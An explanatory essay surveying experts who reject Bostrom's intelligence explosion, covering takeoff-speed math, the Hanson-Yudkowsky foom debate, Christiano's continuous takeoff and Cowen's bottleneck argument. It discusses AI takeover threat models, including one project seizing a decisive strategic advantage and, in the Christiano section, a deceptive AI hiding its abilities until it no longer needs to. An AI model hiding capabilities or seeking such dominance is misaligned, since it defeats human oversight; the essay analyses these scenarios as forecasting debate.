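# Experts who reject Bostrom's intelligence explosion and expect a gradual increase in AI capability

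## What Bostrom claimed and what the gradual view denies

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback process in which AI improves AI, raising its capability far beyond human level in a short time. The best-known defence of the idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Many who reject the idea hold the gradual view that AI capability rises step by step across many tasks, systems and firms, with no single sudden leap. Lists of such people tend to include the economists Robin Hanson and Tyler Cowen and the AI researchers Jeff Hawkins, Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis. These six do not fully agree with one another, and separating Bostrom's argument into its individual claims makes their differences easier to see.

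The idea of an intelligence explosion predates Bostrom's book. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and human intelligence "would be left far behind".

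### The formula

Good did not specify how fast the process would be, and the later dispute is mostly about speed. Bostrom uses "takeoff" for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level. It starts when a machine matches an ordinary adult with access to the usual reference works and computers, and ends when the machine vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. He classifies takeoffs by how long they last.

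| Takeoff | Length | Room to respond | Several projects at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Time to train experts, test approaches and negotiate treaties | Very likely |
| Moderate | Months or years | Existing institutions can react, but there is no time to build new ones | Could go either way |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost none; only earlier preparations count | Very unlikely |

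To judge which is likeliest, Bostrom writes the growth of a system's intelligence as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. Bostrom admits that the formula is only qualitative without units for these quantities. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 post for a reading group on the book, lists the formula as a premise and labels it "true by definition". That seems right, since the formula predicts nothing without assumptions about how the two quantities change.

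Bostrom's main assumption is that programmers and the outside world supply the effort at first, but that past a point he calls the "crossover," the system supplies most of its own improvement. A smarter system is then also a better AI researcher, so optimization power rises with intelligence. In the simplest version, optimization power equals intelligence, I, and the equation becomes dI/dt = I/R, where R is recalcitrance. How fast intelligence grows from a given level then depends only on R.

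- Suppose R stays constant at some value k. Then dI/dt = I/k, and the solution is I = A·e^(t/k), with A the starting level. This is exponential growth, with a doubling time that never changes. Bostrom thinks the doubling time could be mere seconds in some scenarios, but nothing in the equation stops it from being ten years.
- Suppose R rises in proportion to I, so that R = kI. The two I's cancel and dI/dt = 1/k, a straight line. The system keeps getting better at research, the research gets harder at the same rate, and there is no explosion at all.
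- Suppose R falls as 1/I, so that R = k/I. Then dI/dt = I²/k, and the solution reaches infinity at a finite date. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the second takes six months and the third takes three, and the whole infinite series is over within two years. (Physical limits would step in first, as Bostrom says.)

In one intermediate case, R grows as the square root of I, and intelligence then grows as the square of time, which is faster than linear but slower than exponential. So the fact that AI improves AI is compatible with almost any growth curve, including some very gradual ones.

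Bostrom's worked example belongs with the third case. He supposes that outside researchers, working at a constant rate, have been doubling a system's capability every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software together. Since constant effort has produced exponential growth, recalcitrance must have been falling as 1/I. He then supposes that the system reaches crossover, where its own contribution equals everyone else's, and that recalcitrance keeps falling in the same way. If c is the outside effort, dI/dt = (c + I)·I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Capability quadruples about a year after crossover and goes to infinity at 18 months.

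Bostrom offers this as an illustration, and it depends heavily on the assumption that research effort was applied at a "constant rate". If effort had also doubled every 18 months, the same track record would imply constant recalcitrance, and if effort had grown faster, recalcitrance would have been rising. The philosopher David Thorstad later made the growing difficulty of research a main part of his critique.

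### Why Bostrom expects a short takeoff

Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one, though he says a slow one can't be ruled out. He also grants that the base rate for such a large change at that speed is zero, because the nearest historical parallels, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, took from decades to millennia.

Bostrom's reasons concern both the numerator of the fraction, effort, and the denominator, recalcitrance. He expects effort to grow because a machine near human level would attract money and researchers, and after crossover the machine's own work would add to theirs. He thinks this growth alone could produce a fast or moderate takeoff, even if recalcitrance stayed flat or rose slightly.

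Bostrom suggests several ways that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, might drop just when a machine reaches human level. A system might be ready except for one missing insight, and leap from below human level to far above it once someone finds that insight. A general reasoning module might improve for years without visible effect, because an older specialised module still gives better answers, and then overtake it. Bostrom also borrows a point from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that people see a wide gulf between a village idiot and Einstein, but the two are almost the same point on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. A steadily improving AI could cross that gap in a month or so. Recalcitrance might also drop because of what Bostrom calls overhangs, meaning content or hardware that is already available for a system to use. A machine that reads as well as a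 ten-year-old, but at computer speed, could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. A project that reaches human level on modest hardware could buy several orders of magnitude more computing power.

The overhangs look like the weakest part of Bostrom's argument. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* asked why a machine that can read very fast would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. The same question applies to cheap hardware. Bostrom himself limited his argument about content to an AI that reaches human level without having absorbed the material. Developers of large language models trained them on much of the public internet from the start, which used up at least the content overhang early.

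Yudkowsky's scale also has a problem, which the philosopher Magnus Vinding illustrates with chess in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. Computers could beat a beginner in the 1950s but could not beat the world champion until 1997. Crossing the gap between two humans with much the same brain took four decades of programming and about a million times more computing power. Vinding grants that computers crossed it much faster in other games, including Go. The width of the human range seems to depend on the task, so Yudkowsky's point describes a possibility but is a poor basis for a forecast.

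Crossover may also be a long way off. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google. Suppose the company makes finding things online 10 percent faster, and its employees spend about 0.5 percent of their working time searching. Google then saves 0.05 percent of its labour, and its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback loop is real but far too weak to notice. To reach crossover, a project's products would have to do most of the work that goes into the project. The reading-group post identifies the most controversial step in the chapter as the claim that either crossover is close to human level or growth is already explosive before it. Bostrom gives no numbers for how far away crossover is or how much effort would go into the project.

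### One winner

Takeoff speed matters to Bostrom partly because it affects how far one project can get ahead of its competitors. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. To estimate how large a lead might be, he looks at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb, the satellite launcher and the intercontinental missile. The second country to develop each one was between about one month and about 60 months behind the first. A project with a lead in that range would finish a takeoff lasting days before any competitor started, but the same lead would be trivial in a takeoff lasting decades.

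On Bostrom's account, a moderate takeoff, slower than hours or days, can still produce a single winner if capability rises steeply enough at the end. For example, if a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to reach crossover and three months of steep growth after it, a leader who is six months ahead finishes at month 12. The runner-up reaches crossover only at month 15. Bostrom concedes that rivals can narrow the gap by copying the leader's ideas, but answers that a rival too far behind may be unable to use what it copies.

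That answer assumes that one project can supply most of what it needs to grow. A project that buys its chips, tools and ideas from others speeds up only as fast as they do. Whether an explosion could be local, meaning confined to one system or one small team, is therefore a separate question from how fast AI progresses as a whole.

### Five claims, often run together

Arguments about "the intelligence explosion" usually involve at least five claims.

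1. AI will improve AI. AI systems will do the work that makes the next AI systems better, at whatever speed.
2. The process will be fast, with a takeoff of at most a few years.
3. It will be local. One system or one team will outgrow the rest of the world.
4. It is near, meaning years or a few decades away.
5. It is dangerous.

A critic may reject any one of these and accept the others. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He was wrong about this, the fourth claim, but the error does not weaken his argument for the first. He also said that such a machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, so he already treated the fifth claim as a separate question. Bostrom points out that one can expect a takeoff to be a very long way off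 and still expect it to be very quick when it comes. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly treats the arrival of superintelligence within "decades to centuries" as one premise of the book's case and the dominance of a single superintelligent agent as another.

The claims support each other, though mostly in one direction. A faster takeoff is more likely to be local, because small gaps between real rivals then start to matter, and a fast local takeoff is more dangerous because it leaves less time to correct mistakes. But someone who rejects the second and third claims can still think AI very dangerous, for instance because people might misuse it or because many systems together might gradually take over decisions from people.

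The following sections sort experts by these claims. The gradual view denies the third claim outright. It usually denies the second too, but some opponents of a local explosion, including Hanson, still expect very fast growth across the whole economy. The gradual view is compatible with the first claim and implies nothing about the fourth or fifth.

### Two meanings of intelligence

Vinding gives one of the more careful statements of the gradual view. He begins by objecting to how people use the word "intelligence". It can mean cognitive ability, roughly what goes on inside one head or one computer, or it can mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, a definition common in writing about AI. Vinding thinks people show that machines could far exceed humans in cognitive ability and then assume that such machines would also far exceed humanity in the ability to achieve goals.

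His test case is a world where everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would go no faster, and the supply of energy would be the same. People would then improve their technology more quickly, but by his figures most engines and power sources already run at 15 to 40 percent of the efficiency that physics allows, so nobody could double it more than a couple of times. On this account, the ability to get things done belongs to the whole economy, including its mines, power plants, supply chains and accumulated tools as well as its brains. No programmer knows more than a tiny part of how to make a better computer. To outgrow the world in the second sense, one AI would have to outgrow all of that.

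This is a good objection to a careless version of Bostrom's argument, but a weaker one to a careful version. The fact that an engine is close to its physical limit is little evidence of how much better a learning algorithm could be, and cognitive ability could in principle explode first, inside data centres, while roads and power plants stayed as they were. Bostrom also argues that a system good enough at improving intelligence could acquire whatever other intellectual skills it lacked. Vinding's distinction does show that someone still has to explain how a large gain in cognition turns into a large gain in chips, energy and everything else, and how long that takes.

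### Machines already improve machines

Vinding's other main argument is historical. People have always used their best tools to build the next ones, and computers have long been superhuman at parts of the job. His central example in *When Machines Improve Machines* comes from a 2010 essay by the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel designs its processors with large teams of people and computers. Faster chips speed up the design computers, which can then run better simulations and take more work off the engineers, leading to faster chips. This is recursive self-improvement with superhuman components, but it is also subject to negative feedback. Naam observed that growth at Intel, as at other large technology firms, had slowed as the company got bigger. Vinding asks why cleverer software should cause a break when the loop has run for decades without accelerating out of control.

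The obvious reply is that every turn of that loop still needed human engineers, who did not speed up as Intel's computers became many orders of magnitude faster. In a 2012 passage that Vinding quotes, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon say the explosion starts when an AI is better than humans at designing AI, because only then does each improvement also improve "the intelligence that does the improving". In Bostrom's terms, Intel never came near crossover. Bostrom and Vinding both predict ordinary growth before crossover, so decades of it don't show which of them is right.

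Suppose a new chip takes 12 months to develop: six of thinking by engineers, three of computation, and three of manufacturing and testing. With infinitely fast computers, the cycle would still take nine months. That is the reply to Vinding, and it explains why faster computers alone never set off a runaway. If an AI that works a hundred times faster than the engineers then took over the thinking, the cycle would drop to just over three months, a quarter of the original time. It would stay there because manufacturing and testing would take as long as before.

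In an essay, Lukas Gloor, a writer on AI risk, imagined a hundred copies of the best AI scientists running on computers and doing years of research in weeks. Vinding, in response, doubts that human slowness is the main obstacle. Researchers often leave simulations running at full capacity while they sleep, so the scarce input is computing power, and a faster researcher would have to wait for it too. Copies of scientists would also use up hardware that could have run those simulations. Vinding argues that even with a million times as many agents writing software, hardware production and energy would soon limit progress, and the question would become whether the whole economy could grow explosively. He accepts that the economy's growth rate has jumped in the past, but doubts it will jump again because economic growth and hardware progress have both been slowing.

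History alone can't settle this disagreement. The reply to Vinding shows that removing humans from the loop would be new, but his answer shows that it need not cause an explosion if the next slowest step is almost as slow. His evidence that it is almost as slow is indirect. He thinks modern machine learning succeeded mostly because hardware finally made old ideas practical, which would mean that computing power limits progress more than ideas do. But the chip factory example favors his view, since it involves manufacturing. Much of the work of improving AI is on software, where the slow steps are experiments and training runs. The disagreement depends more on how much of the cycle those steps take up, and whether better ideas can shorten them, than on whether machines have helped to build machines before.

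## Robin Hanson's argument against a local explosion

Even if better ideas can shorten the slow steps in AI research, it matters who can use them. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who earlier spent nine years in AI research, has argued since 2008 that such ideas would spread widely. He accepts that machines may one day do nearly all mental work better than people, but rejects the local explosion.

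Hanson's main opponent has been Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose scale from the village idiot to Einstein appears in Bostrom's book. In late 2008 they had a long exchange on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about "foom", their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts, along with a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate at the trading firm Jane Street. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming or industry did of theirs, and Hanson argued that they wouldn't.

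### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson argued in the 2008 exchange that people use tools to improve other tools, and that these improvements sometimes form a loop in which A improves B, B improves C and C improves A. When such a loop is short and strong, the whole set improves quickly for a while, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms soon run out, and by his count no more than three in human history permanently changed the growth rate of the world economy.

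The company, UberTool, believes it has found a set of tools that could start another storm. It plans to keep its improvements to itself and reveal itself only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's real-world comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have ever had such a lead on such a general technology. But the tools didn't make the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves, and in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well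 as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop lacked "recursivity", his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A mouse makes a programmer slightly faster but leaves the programmer's brain unchanged. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the concept and didn't see why AIs would build on their earlier wins any more than human teams with tools do. Engelbart's case is good evidence that foresight and a head start aren't enough, but people still did the thinking there, as they did at Intel.

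### Why the size of innovations matters

Hanson also listed the factors that decide how far the best competitor in a field pulls ahead of the others. The gap grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when early wins bring resources for later ones. It shrinks when competitors need each other's products, follow shared standards or can see what the others are doing. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Yudkowsky accepted all of these factors and added some of his own. So they disagreed mainly about how strong each factor would be for AI.

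The factor Hanson has stressed most is lumpiness, meaning how much of the progress in a field arrives in a few large pieces. It affects locality because larger pieces make it more likely that one team gets far ahead by luck. Suppose several equally good teams each expect 1,000 small discoveries a year, arriving at random. Chance will typically move a team's total by about 32, the square root of 1,000, which is only 3 percent, so no team gets far ahead. If the same progress came in four big discoveries a year, chance would typically move the total by two, or 50 percent, and some team would probably get far ahead.

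Lumpiness also affects how much warning people get. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson imagines that human-level AI is a single lump that could arrive at any time, with an average wait of two centuries. It would then have a one in 200 chance of arriving next year, which he agrees is high enough to justify doing something now. If it instead takes a great many small steps, it will take about two centuries, give or take 10 percent, and people will see it coming.

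As evidence that most innovations are small, Hanson points to research on innovation in general and to locomotives, where the performance of the best one available has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. He also notes that the most cited papers in a field collect a fairly small fraction of all its citations, and that this pattern is much the same in every field. A big idea usually needs many small ones before it works, which smooths its effect.

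The citation evidence is weaker than the rest. Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, which may have little to do with how much it improves a machine. A field where small contributions make up most of the total can also still produce a rare large one, and a single contribution would be enough for a local explosion if it were large enough and stayed secret.

The other half of Hanson's case is that innovations leak and people trade them. He set it out in *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a response to Bostrom's book that Arjun Panickssery reprints in the collection *Our Future*. Hanson defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. He argues that brains and computers both do these tasks by combining modules, and that the brain's modules are numerous and well honed. Software that competes with them is slow to write because a module that works in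 one setting often fails in another. When a team finds an improvement, it usually sells access to it. The sales fund the team's next project, and the buyers benefit too.

Hanson then turned to Bostrom's graph of a takeoff, in which one system's ability climbs steeply past two flat lines, one for a single human with the usual tools and one for all of humanity. He inferred from the flat lines that the project building the system isn't sharing its innovations and that nobody else's tools are improving much. A small project would then have to become better at software innovation than the rest of the world combined, and Hanson asked how it plausibly could.

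Trade doesn't quite rule out a local explosion. A secretive project can still read what others publish and buy what they sell, so it can keep its own improvements secret while using everyone else's. But it gives up the income from selling its improvements and the corrections that outside users would supply. Losing that income is a serious handicap for a project that needs a lot of computing power, unless it has rich backers.

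### The scenario in *The Age of Em*

Hanson's fullest description of the scenario he is attacking is in *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a future economy of emulated human brains. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the passage. In the scenario, a single AI and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a world scale. The team finds one big innovation in the overall design of AI software, and after applying it, the team and AI quickly find several related ones. Soon they are better than everyone else combined at some mixture of stealing resources and making the AI smarter, and they use this advantage to gather more resources until they outweigh the whole world economy. This all takes days to months. Hanson says it reminds him of a "super-villain comic book plot".

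A local explosion would require a very powerful set of architectural innovations that nobody has yet discovered, and that one team could find first and keep secret for long enough. Hanson gives fifteen reasons to doubt this, several of them about architecture. He says that in 60 years of AI research, high-level architecture had made only a modest difference to system performance, new architectural proposals were increasingly rare, and progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. He compares brains to cities and ecosystems, where many capable details matter more than the overall plan.

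Other reasons for expecting a local explosion concern general intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a single underlying ability that a designer could increase. Hanson replies that the same pattern would appear if every task used many separate modules, because people with better modules would do better at most tasks. He also denies that a few geniuses produce most research progress, or that intelligence is far more productive in research than in other work.

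Hanson's list is terse, and a reader of the post complained that the works he cites don't support his claims nearly as strongly as he states them. Muehlhauser, who regards Hanson as one of the best-informed critics of a local explosion, agreed. One of the fifteen reasons also soon looked weaker. A year after Hanson wrote that new architectures were increasingly rare, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Its large effect on performance counts against Hanson's claim that architecture matters little, but Google's competitors adopted the published design, which supports his claim that innovations leak.

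### Apes and humans

Yudkowsky's best-known counterexample is human evolution. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes it, the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step changed little, but the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons, and one species took over the planet. If larger brains can produce such a sudden jump in ability, larger AI systems might too, and nobody would know in advance which increase in size would cause it.

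Hanson answers that the brains of humans and other primates differ only modestly, and that humans owe their success to culture. In *A History of Foom* (2013), another post in *Our Future*, he says the key change was the ability to copy other people's behaviour reliably, which let useful habits build up without genetic change. Chimpanzees are fairly good at this, but not good enough to keep the process going. That suggests a threshold, because culture grows only while each generation adds more tricks than it loses. A small difference in brains that crosses this threshold can then produce a huge difference in results.

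This explains how humans came to dominate without supposing a brilliant new brain design, but the example can still be used against Hanson, because on his account a modest change near a threshold gave one species control of the world. An AI might also face a threshold, such as the point where it can complete a research project without help. Hanson's better defence is that culture spread among many competing human groups, none of which gained complete control. His threshold also depends on copying from others, so a species benefits by sharing, while a secret project would have to cross an AI threshold alone.

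### A system that rewrites its own improver

Yudkowsky thinks AI differs from every earlier tool mainly because an AI could rewrite the code that does its own thinking. He illustrates the point with Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every 18 months. If the chip designers were minds running a million times as fast as human ones, they would do 18 months of thinking in about 47 seconds. Yudkowsky asks whether anyone would still expect the next generation of chips to take a year and a half. He concludes that past growth rates reflect what human minds achieved, so they are a poor guide once the minds change.

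Hanson had answered part of this in *A.I. Old-Timers* (2008), a post from before the main debate. He granted that an AI with a well-chosen modular structure might change itself more easily than people can. But people also reorganize their institutions and train themselves to think in new ways, and he doubted that easier editing could let one computer gain control of humanity's fate within months. "So many other huge barriers to such growth loom," he wrote. Being able to change any line of a program doesn't help an AI know which change would improve it. He says elsewhere that people already try to invent better ways of inventing, and find it very hard.

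Yudkowsky's argument supports a fast explosion better than a local one. If every laboratory has minds that run a million times as fast, no laboratory gains on the others. Speed helps one project win only by widening a lead it already has. If capability doubles every two years, a project three months ahead is about 9 percent more capable than its nearest rival. If capability doubles every month, the same three months make it eight times as capable. Whether that lead lasts depends on how quickly the project's ideas leak and the rival can copy them.

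### AlphaGo Zero and language models

Yudkowsky found new evidence in 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from its rules alone, by playing against itself. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had trained partly on human games. Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* quotes Yudkowsky's comment that AlphaGo Zero "entirely discarded" human knowledge of Go and then performed better. Yudkowsky also stressed how fast it improved, and concluded that a program doesn't even need to improve itself for its progress to look like foom.

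Go players had built up that knowledge over centuries, so this result was strong evidence against the idea that ability consists mostly of accumulated content. In the interview with AI Impacts, Hanson accepted that AlphaGo was a lump, and that it looked out of line with smooth progress spread evenly across all teams. But he said it was in line with the previous 70 years, in which computing had produced other lumps of that size. He recalled that in the 1960s people thought a machine able to play chess could do anything, because they hadn't appreciated how many kinds of task there are. He said an experienced researcher could list the simplifying assumptions that made AlphaGo's problem easier. Very few jobs resemble Go, which has fixed rules, a board that both players can see in full, and games that a computer can easily play against itself millions of times.

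In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI would consist of many separate services, often from different firms, rather than one general agent. Hanson welcomed this view as similar to his own in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, published on Overcoming Bias, but noted that Drexler's claim was about whether tasks divide up, while his was about innovations. He also quoted two AI researchers who disagreed with Drexler. Rohin Shah thought deep learning had shown that a system trained on a whole task beats one assembled from hand-designed parts. Richard Ngo thought that services needing similar abilities would merge because merging would be more efficient.

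Hanson compared worries about a local explosion to the prediction by Marx and Engels that a few monopolies would take over each industry. He wrote that most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would grow that large, because firms tend to do better small unless they have special reasons to be big. He admitted that machine learning systems had less visible structure than the software they replaced, but expected much larger ones to need more of it.

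On this point Shah and Ngo look closer to what happened. One language model now translates, writes programs and answers legal questions, which used to take separate products. During the 2008 debate Hanson defended Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense facts by hand. He was right that a capable system would need an enormous amount of content, but a fairly simple program learned that content from text. Yudkowsky was right about the power of general methods but said much less about how much data and hardware they would need. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 as the sum of many small improvements, which is how Hanson said software gets better. GPT-4 also used far more computing power, so those improvements don't explain the whole gain.

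Neither man's picture of the mind settles who is right about a local explosion, though. Language models learned from text by people around the world, on chips that other companies made, and several competing firms now have systems of similar ability. Even a very general system can therefore depend on the rest of the world, and Hanson's argument still stands although his preferred route to AI failed.

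### Fast growth for everyone

Hanson expects very fast growth across the whole economy because he models history as a series of growth modes, each with its own fairly steady doubling time. His estimates, which go back to a paper he wrote in 2000, are roughly these:

| Growth mode | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 280 times |
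| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times |
| Next mode, projected | A few months or less | 60 times or more |

The projection follows from the last column. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 280 is about three weeks. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply, quotes Hanson's 2023 version. Hanson says that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a new transition sometime in the next few centuries. The transition would last about a decade, and afterwards output might double "every few months or faster". At one doubling every three months, the economy would grow sixteenfold in a year. However, the projection does little more than extend a pattern from two earlier transitions, which are a very small sample.

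In *A History of Foom*, Hanson attributes each speed-up to a better way of sharing innovations. Farmers could send seeds and animals along trade routes, and a new kind of seed worked in many places without anyone copying the behaviour behind it. Early industrial growth came partly from networks of experimenters who reported their results in journals and at meetings. Hanson suggests that the next mode could come from brain emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains, because copying a trained mind is quicker than training another one.

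This explanation also helps with a difficulty in Hanson's position. If output doubles every three months, a firm three months ahead is twice as large as its rival, so fast growth ought to favour a local winner. But if growth speeds up because ideas spread faster, the rival also catches up faster. Hanson argued in 2008 that the first movers in farming and industry gained less over others than early forms of life did, mainly because information by then leaked more easily. His argument assumes that the next speed-up will have a similar cause, so it would not apply to a burst of research inside a company that publishes nothing.

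J Storrs Hall, who also writes about the future of AI, described a similar process in a comment under Muehlhauser's post. Once AI visibly works, it attracts money and talent, which speed up results and bring in more money. He compared this to aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstration in Paris. This feedback loop involves investors and a whole industry, so it can be powerful without being local. Hall thought Hanson was probably right about foom but had weak grounds for expecting brain emulations before AI. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain emulation.

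The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in a decentralized way, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. Caplan argued that self-reinforcing processes in the real world level off, so each round of self-improvement should bring a smaller gain than the one before. Several readers replied that AI capability could level off far above human ability.

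Hanson doesn't promise that things will go well for humans. Richard Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson predicts artificial life will eventually take over the earth, and that its values will probably differ a good deal from ours.

### Christiano's continuous takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, revived and extended some of Hanson's arguments in a 2018 essay called *Takeoff Speeds*. He argues that before anyone builds a transformative AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has large effects. Unlike Hanson, he doesn't rely on emulations or a theory of growth modes.

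Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles begins. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19 percent a year, several times the present rate. If output grows by 10, 15, 25 and 35 percent in four successive years, more than doubling, and then doubles again in the fifth, the prediction holds. If it grows by 4, 4, 5 and 6 percent and then doubles in a single year, the prediction fails. The growth Christiano calls slow would still be by far the fastest ever recorded. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

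Hanson's projection would narrowly pass the test. If the growth rate climbs by a constant percentage each year for ten years, taking the doubling time from 15 years to three months, the first four-year doubling runs from about the start of year 2 to the end of year 5. The first one-year doubling begins about a year later, early in year 7.

Yudkowsky has practical objections to the test as well as a deeper one. Governments can delay useful products, so an AI able to drive cars might exist for years without adding much to output. He has said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car. A deceptive AI might also hide its abilities until it no longer needed to. In both cases, ability could rise smoothly with almost no effect on economic statistics until very late.

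His deeper objection is that some inventions have no useful weaker version. A bomb either sets off a nuclear chain reaction or it doesn't, and the Wright brothers didn't succeed by making a failed aeroplane four times as large. The same article illustrates how even steady progress can surprise people. If an AI's effective IQ tripled every year, its rise from 5 to 15 would lead to a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 would change everything.

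The two men ended up arguing about the evolution of humans from chimpanzee-like ancestors. It took about seven million years, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. Scaled to the history of AI since the 1950s, that is about one year, which would be too short for Christiano's four-year doubling. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so easy improvements in those abilities were still available. The article compares this to a company that makes excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales would leap on the day it opened one. AI companies are trying hard to make their systems useful, so they should already have made any such easy improvements.

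Yudkowsky agreed that aiming for general ability should change the shape of the curve, but not that it guarantees a long stretch of nearly human systems with nearly human effects. On self-improvement, Christiano replied that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. By the time anyone built I. J. Good's machine, weaker machines would already have sped up progress, so its builders would have less of a lead to exploit. Christiano's argument is persuasive where many firms compete on the same products, but weaker for abilities that a company uses only in its own laboratory, where outsiders can't buy them and they barely show up in output statistics.

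### Hanson after ChatGPT

Hanson (2023) restated his case against foom in *AI risk, again*, a response to the alarm that followed ChatGPT. A post on the forum LessWrong, *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand*, quotes some of the conditions he thinks a takeover requires. The system would have to be far smarter than its rivals in almost every important area and extremely good at managing its own "now-enormous internal coordination problems". It would also have to be a full agent with its own plans, not just a tool. A comment under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an article that scores the two men's predictions, puts Hanson's estimate of the chance of AI doom below 1 percent and Yudkowsky's above 99 percent.

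Multiplying the probabilities of many conditions easily produces a figure that low. Seven independent conditions with a 50 percent chance each would all hold less than 1 percent of the time. But these conditions aren't independent, since a system far smarter than its rivals in most areas is probably also better at coordinating its own parts. The true figure could therefore be much higher.

Hanson's timeline has changed little. In 2014 he wrote that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". In 2019 he still put human-level AI at least a century away and saw no sign that the AI boom of the time differed from earlier ones. In a public debate in 2024 he again said it could take about a hundred years. AI progress since then has made such dates hard to defend, and these statements are too early to show how he would interpret it. His case against a local explosion doesn't depend on these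 dates, since innovations could be small and spread easily between teams even in a field that moves quickly.

In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson said his view could shift if single innovations greatly improved a system's performance, or if human brains were shown to differ from those of other primates in an important architectural feature. He also wanted someone to measure AI progress by tracking how many American jobs machines were taking over. That measure may lag badly, because an employer can take years to reorganize around a machine that already does the work.

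## Cowen and the growth economists: limits set by bottlenecks

Hanson thinks the world economy may one day double every few months. Tyler Cowen, who teaches in the same economics department, thinks AI will raise annual US growth from about 2 percent to about 2.5 percent. Both expect very capable machines, but Cowen thinks the people and institutions around them will determine how fast the economy grows.

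### Cowen's half a percentage point

In a January 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Cowen why AI wouldn't produce growth of 20 percent a year or more. Cowen first pointed to the slow sectors of the US economy. By his rough figures, government consumption makes up 18 percent of the economy, health care almost 20 and education 6 or 7, and adding nonprofits brings the total to about half. He expects organisations in these sectors to use AI badly but survive anyway, so replacing them would take perhaps 30 years.

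Slow sectors also tend to grow as a share of the economy, an effect that economists call cost disease. A string quartet takes four players as long to perform as it did in 1800, but their wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, expects AI to strengthen this effect, because the slow sectors' share of GDP rises as the fast sectors become more efficient.

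Patel objected that AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many workers. Cowen replied that cost disease is one case of the more general rule that when one input becomes plentiful, the others limit output more tightly. Even if AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs still depends on how fast the Food and Drug Administration approves them. Cowen also borrows the O-ring model, in which the worst performer sets the productivity of a whole team. He says the worst performers in a team of people and AIs will soon be the people, and working with them will waste most of a better model's extra intelligence.

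Cowen's argument does not rest on a low opinion of the models, and he told Patel that most economists are "out to lunch" about strong AI. He trusts the experts on each question, which means AI researchers on how good the models will get and people who study past technologies on how fast they will spread. Electricity took up to 40 years to spread, and he expects AI to be quicker.

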